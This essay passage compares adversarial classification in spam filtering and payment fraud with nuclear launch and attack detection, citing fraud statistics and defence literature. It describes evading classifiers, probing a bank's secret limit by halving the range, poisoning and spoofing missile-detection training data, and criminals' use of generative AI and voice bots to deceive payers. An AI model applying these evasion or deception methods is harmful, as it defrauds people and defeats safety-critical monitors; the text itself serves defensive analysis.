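Dalvi and colleagues tested their model on a spam filter, using 2,412 genuine messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer earned 20 points for each message that got through and lost one point for each innocent-looking word added. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. A filter that accounted for the added words missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the second filter missed 164.

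When the game with added words continued, it never settled. The spammer's favourite words became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then stopped treating them as suspicious, and the spammer began using them again.

These results probably overstate how well the defender would do, because the defender knows exactly what the spammer gives up to use each disguise and has training data that nobody has tampered with. The spammer also has an unrealistic advantage in knowing the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek criticise that assumption in *Adversarial Learning*, but they also give efficient methods for learning enough about a simple classifier to evade it.

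### Fraud after stronger authentication

EU law requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which means two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. This makes stolen card details less useful but does not help when a fraudster persuades the real customer to pay.

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank collect figures from payment firms across the European Economic Area. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* gives the share of fraudulent credit transfers in which the fraudster had manipulated the payer.

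| Credit-transfer fraud by manipulation of the payer | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the value | 65% | 74% |
| Share of the number | 55% | 71% |

Fraudulent transfers rose by 24% in 2024 to €2.5 billion, while card fraud rose by only 4% to €1.3 billion. Based on the totals and shares, transfers by manipulated payers grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while other transfer fraud fell slightly, from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion. The growing share of transfers by manipulated payers therefore reflects a real increase in deception.

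Some of this increase probably came from fraudsters moving to deception because authentication had made other methods harder. Inside the European Economic Area, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. *IOCTA 2026* (2026), an assessment of internet crime by the EU police agency Europol, calls the prominence of phishing "a direct adaptation" to two-factor authentication. The EBA (2025) concluded that authentication still works against the fraud it was meant to stop, but that manipulation of payers requires new measures.

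The data cannot show how much of the increase is displacement, because they start in 2022, after the authentication rules took effect. Banks also choose which payments to exempt. Credit transfers with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without it, probably because banks exempt the safest ones. Social media also give fraudsters more ways to reach victims, and instant transfers leave less time to stop a payment. Over three years, the number of instant transfers grew by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%.

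The 2024 figures were still the latest for Europe in June 2026, according to nocash.ro's *The future of fraud fighting* (2026). Newer figures from Cyprus are consistent with them. Manipulation of the payer accounted for 59% of fraudulent transfers in Cyprus in the first half of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026). In August, Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) put the share at 70%, though a few cases can change the figure in such a small country.

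### Cheaper deception with AI

Europol reports that criminals use generative AI to impersonate bank staff and police officers, write scripts for call centres and personalise their stories. Voice bots call large numbers of people and pass promising targets to human fraudsters. Europol said that AI agents that plan and carry out whole schemes were still developing in early 2026, but expected them to make online fraud far worse.

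In the worked example, AI lowers the cost of the disguise. If tricking a customer costs $70 instead of $110, the fraudsters profit by $30 per payment and resume the fraud. Their 30 payments are now hidden among 5,000 honest ones, a share of 0.6%. Blocking all of these payments would cost the bank $25,000 a day to save $3,000, so it needs another way to tell the fraudulent ones from the honest ones.

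The FBI received 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 4% of all reported losses, or about $40,000 per complaint. 2025 was the first year the FBI's annual report had a section on AI, so the figures do not show a trend. They may also be too low, because victims cannot always tell that a voice or message was AI-generated.

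Investment fraud cost Americans $8.6 billion in the same year, while card and check fraud cost them $282 million, according to the FBI. The real gap is probably smaller, because people usually report a stolen card to their bank rather than the FBI.

### How fraud teams keep up

Fraud teams retrain their classifiers often, because each new fraud method soon produces training data. Suppose a new method works 1,000 times a day for 30 days before the bank has enough labels to stop it. If each fraud takes €76, the European average for card fraud in 2024, the bank and its customers would lose about €2.3 million, which is painful but affordable. The bank would also gain 30,000 positive examples, about 60 times as many as in the standard card-fraud data set.

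Fraud teams also combine several kinds of signal, such as the device, the location, the amount and the receiving account's history. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the fraudster has to disguise only the features that the classifier uses, so each added signal can make fraud harder. Signals about the recipient are especially useful when a fraudster tricks the customer into paying, because the device and fingerprint really are the customer's. Since October 2025, most payment firms in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account.

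Banks keep their detection rules secret, but fraudsters can learn something about them from every approved or declined payment. If a bank blocked all payments above a secret limit between €1 and €1,024, a fraudster could find the limit to the nearest euro in about ten attempts by halving the range each time. Fraudsters can also easily make many attempts. Europol describes a Latvian network whose 40,000 SIM cards helped criminals create more than 49 million online accounts. Secrecy therefore delays fraudsters until the bank next retrains its model, which may change the limit.

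Random review of approved payments catches a few of the frauds that the classifier misses, but it is a weak deterrent. In the worked example, checking 5% of approved payments would cut the average profit on a fraud at a familiar shop from $40 to $35.

This adaptation works because losses are small, frequent and soon visible. European payment firms reported 19.6 million fraudulent transactions in 2024, about 37 a minute. The fraud rate stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments from 2022 to 2024, so adaptation kept fraud roughly in proportion to payments but did not reduce the rate. Banks may also have less reason to fight deception than card theft, because customers bore about 85% of losses from transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% for card fraud.

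### Five differences from a nuclear opponent

| | Payment fraudster | State planning a nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | millions a year | none so far with missiles, and perhaps only one ever |
| Size of a single loss | on average €76 by card and €2,155 by transfer | at least a city |
| Time to learn | days or weeks | perhaps none after the first attack |
| Ability to probe | many cheap attempts, each with a quick answer | few, risky attempts, with answers that are hard to observe |
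| Aims | to make a fraud look honest | a missed attack, a false alarm or a rival with reliable warning |

In fraud, the attacker often succeeds in the first round and the bank recovers in later ones. A country under nuclear attack might have no later rounds in which to recover. The ordinary spam filter missed all 481 messages in the first round.

The attacker also has much more to lose than a fraudster does. Let q be the chance that an attack succeeds, G the attacker's gain if it does, and L the attacker's loss if it fails. An attack is worth trying when

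qG > (1 − q)L

which rearranges to

q > L / (G + L)

If a successful fraud earns $99 and a declined payment costs the fraudster $1, fraud is profitable at any success rate above 1%. If failure would bring nuclear retaliation 99 times as bad as success is good, the attacker has to be more than 99% sure of success. An imperfect warning system can therefore still deter an attack, and so can submarines that would retaliate even if the warning failed. But this calculation assumes that the alternative to attacking is peace. A leader who believes that the other side is about to strike may accept much worse odds.

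Probing is also harder for a state. It can watch how a rival reacts to its missile tests, but it does not get an immediate answer like "payment declined", and a probe that looks too much like an attack could start a war. An attacker would therefore be less certain than a fraudster that a disguise will work. This helps the defender, but without probes to study, the defender does not learn which disguises the attacker is considering.

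A state's aims are also more varied than a fraudster's. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a War on the Rocks essay by two staff members of the US National Defense University, warns that an enemy might encourage operators to explain away a real attack, or cause false alarms so that they hesitate when an attack is real. If the yearly risk of attack is 1%, an opponent who raises the yearly chance of a serious false alarm from 1% to 10% cuts the probability that an alarm is real from 50% to 9%, even if the system detects attacks as well as before. A government might respond to the false alarms by requiring more sensors to agree, which would make it more likely to miss a real attack.

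Unlike a fraudster, a nuclear rival may want the detector to work. Horowitz and colleagues cite the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued that the threat of mutual destruction gave both superpowers "every inducement" to make accidental war less likely. A country that does not intend to attack gains nothing if a false alarm leads its rival to launch, so it has good reason to announce its rocket tests. It might want the rival's warning system to fail if it later decided to attack.

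### Launch detection

Physics constrains an attacker more than a fraudster. A fraudster can change the shop, the amount or the device for a few dollars, but a long-range missile needs an enormous amount of energy in a short time. Accelerating a one-tonne payload to 7 kilometres per second takes at least

½ × 1,000 kg × (7,000 m/s)² = 24.5 billion joules

Over a three-minute burn, that averages about 136 megawatts, comparable to the output of a small power station. The engine has to produce far more, because it also lifts the rocket's own fuel and loses energy in its exhaust. An attacker cannot run such an engine without producing a great deal of heat, which infrared satellites can detect.

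In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, this is a feature that an adversary cannot feasibly change. Launch detectors should rely on such features as much as possible. A classifier trained on peacetime tests might instead learn that real launches come from a few known ranges, but an opponent can easily launch from elsewhere. Engineers can check for this by removing the launch site and other easily changed features, retraining the classifier and measuring how far recall falls on held-out launches.

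Other countries decide which missiles to test, where and when, so potential opponents have partly chosen the examples in the archive. Horowitz and colleagues list two related weaknesses of machine learning. Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that a system learns the wrong thing, and spoofing means giving a trained network false data that it misidentifies with high confidence. Recording where each example came from would help against poisoning, and a physical check on each track would help against some kinds of spoofing.

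The physical argument is strongest for large rockets under good observation. Small rockets produce less heat, clouds can hide part of the burn, and an opponent who cannot hide a launch might still interfere with the sensors or computers that report it. A false track can also originate inside a computer, as in the 1979 alarm, and heat protects against this only if operators can check the track against the sensors' raw data.

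In a war with conventional missiles, if the enemy changes its methods and a launch detector's filter starts missing launches, engineers can retrain it on the new launches, much as a bank retrains its fraud model. They will have fewer examples than a bank, and people may die before they correct the problem. Even so, fraud teams' methods apply more directly here than in any other part of missile warning.

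### Attack detection

A missile's heat does not show what the missile carries or why somebody launched it. According to the War on the Rocks essay, an attack becomes unmistakably nuclear with the flash of detonation, which American satellites carry special sensors to detect. The flash would be very hard to fake, but it comes too late for a leader who plans to launch before the warheads land.

Evidence of intent before an explosion is much easier to manipulate than evidence of the explosion itself. A government can announce a test that is really an attack, or move its forces to look threatening when it has no plan to strike. Hiding the preparations for a large attack would be harder, but such preparations are ambiguous even when nobody hides them. A classifier trained on these signals would resemble a spam filter that relies on words the spammer can change, but engineers would not have millions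 of later examples to correct it with.

Developers could replace some of the missing rounds with simulated ones, in which one team would improve the detector while a red team looked for ways to defeat it. The War on the Rocks essay recommends using a red team to train crews, in exercises that combine surprise attacks, cyberattacks and false information. Such a contest can reveal weaknesses that a fixed list of scenarios would miss. But the red team has to guess what a real opponent wants and what each disguise would require of that opponent, so a detector that wins every simulated round may still fail against a real attack.

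Because nuclear adversaries share an interest in avoiding accidental war, they can use cooperation as a defence, which banks cannot do with fraudsters. The essay proposes making data from the detonation sensors public, so that other countries could check whether an explosion was nuclear. For example, if a solar storm caused a power cut while India and Pakistan were close to war, the data could show that no nuclear weapon had gone off.

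Cooperation between governments also has to allow for deception. Officers should see another government's notice of a test launch, because it may explain a real track, but software should never use such a notice to dismiss a track automatically. Otherwise, an attacker could easily disguise a launch by sending a false notice.
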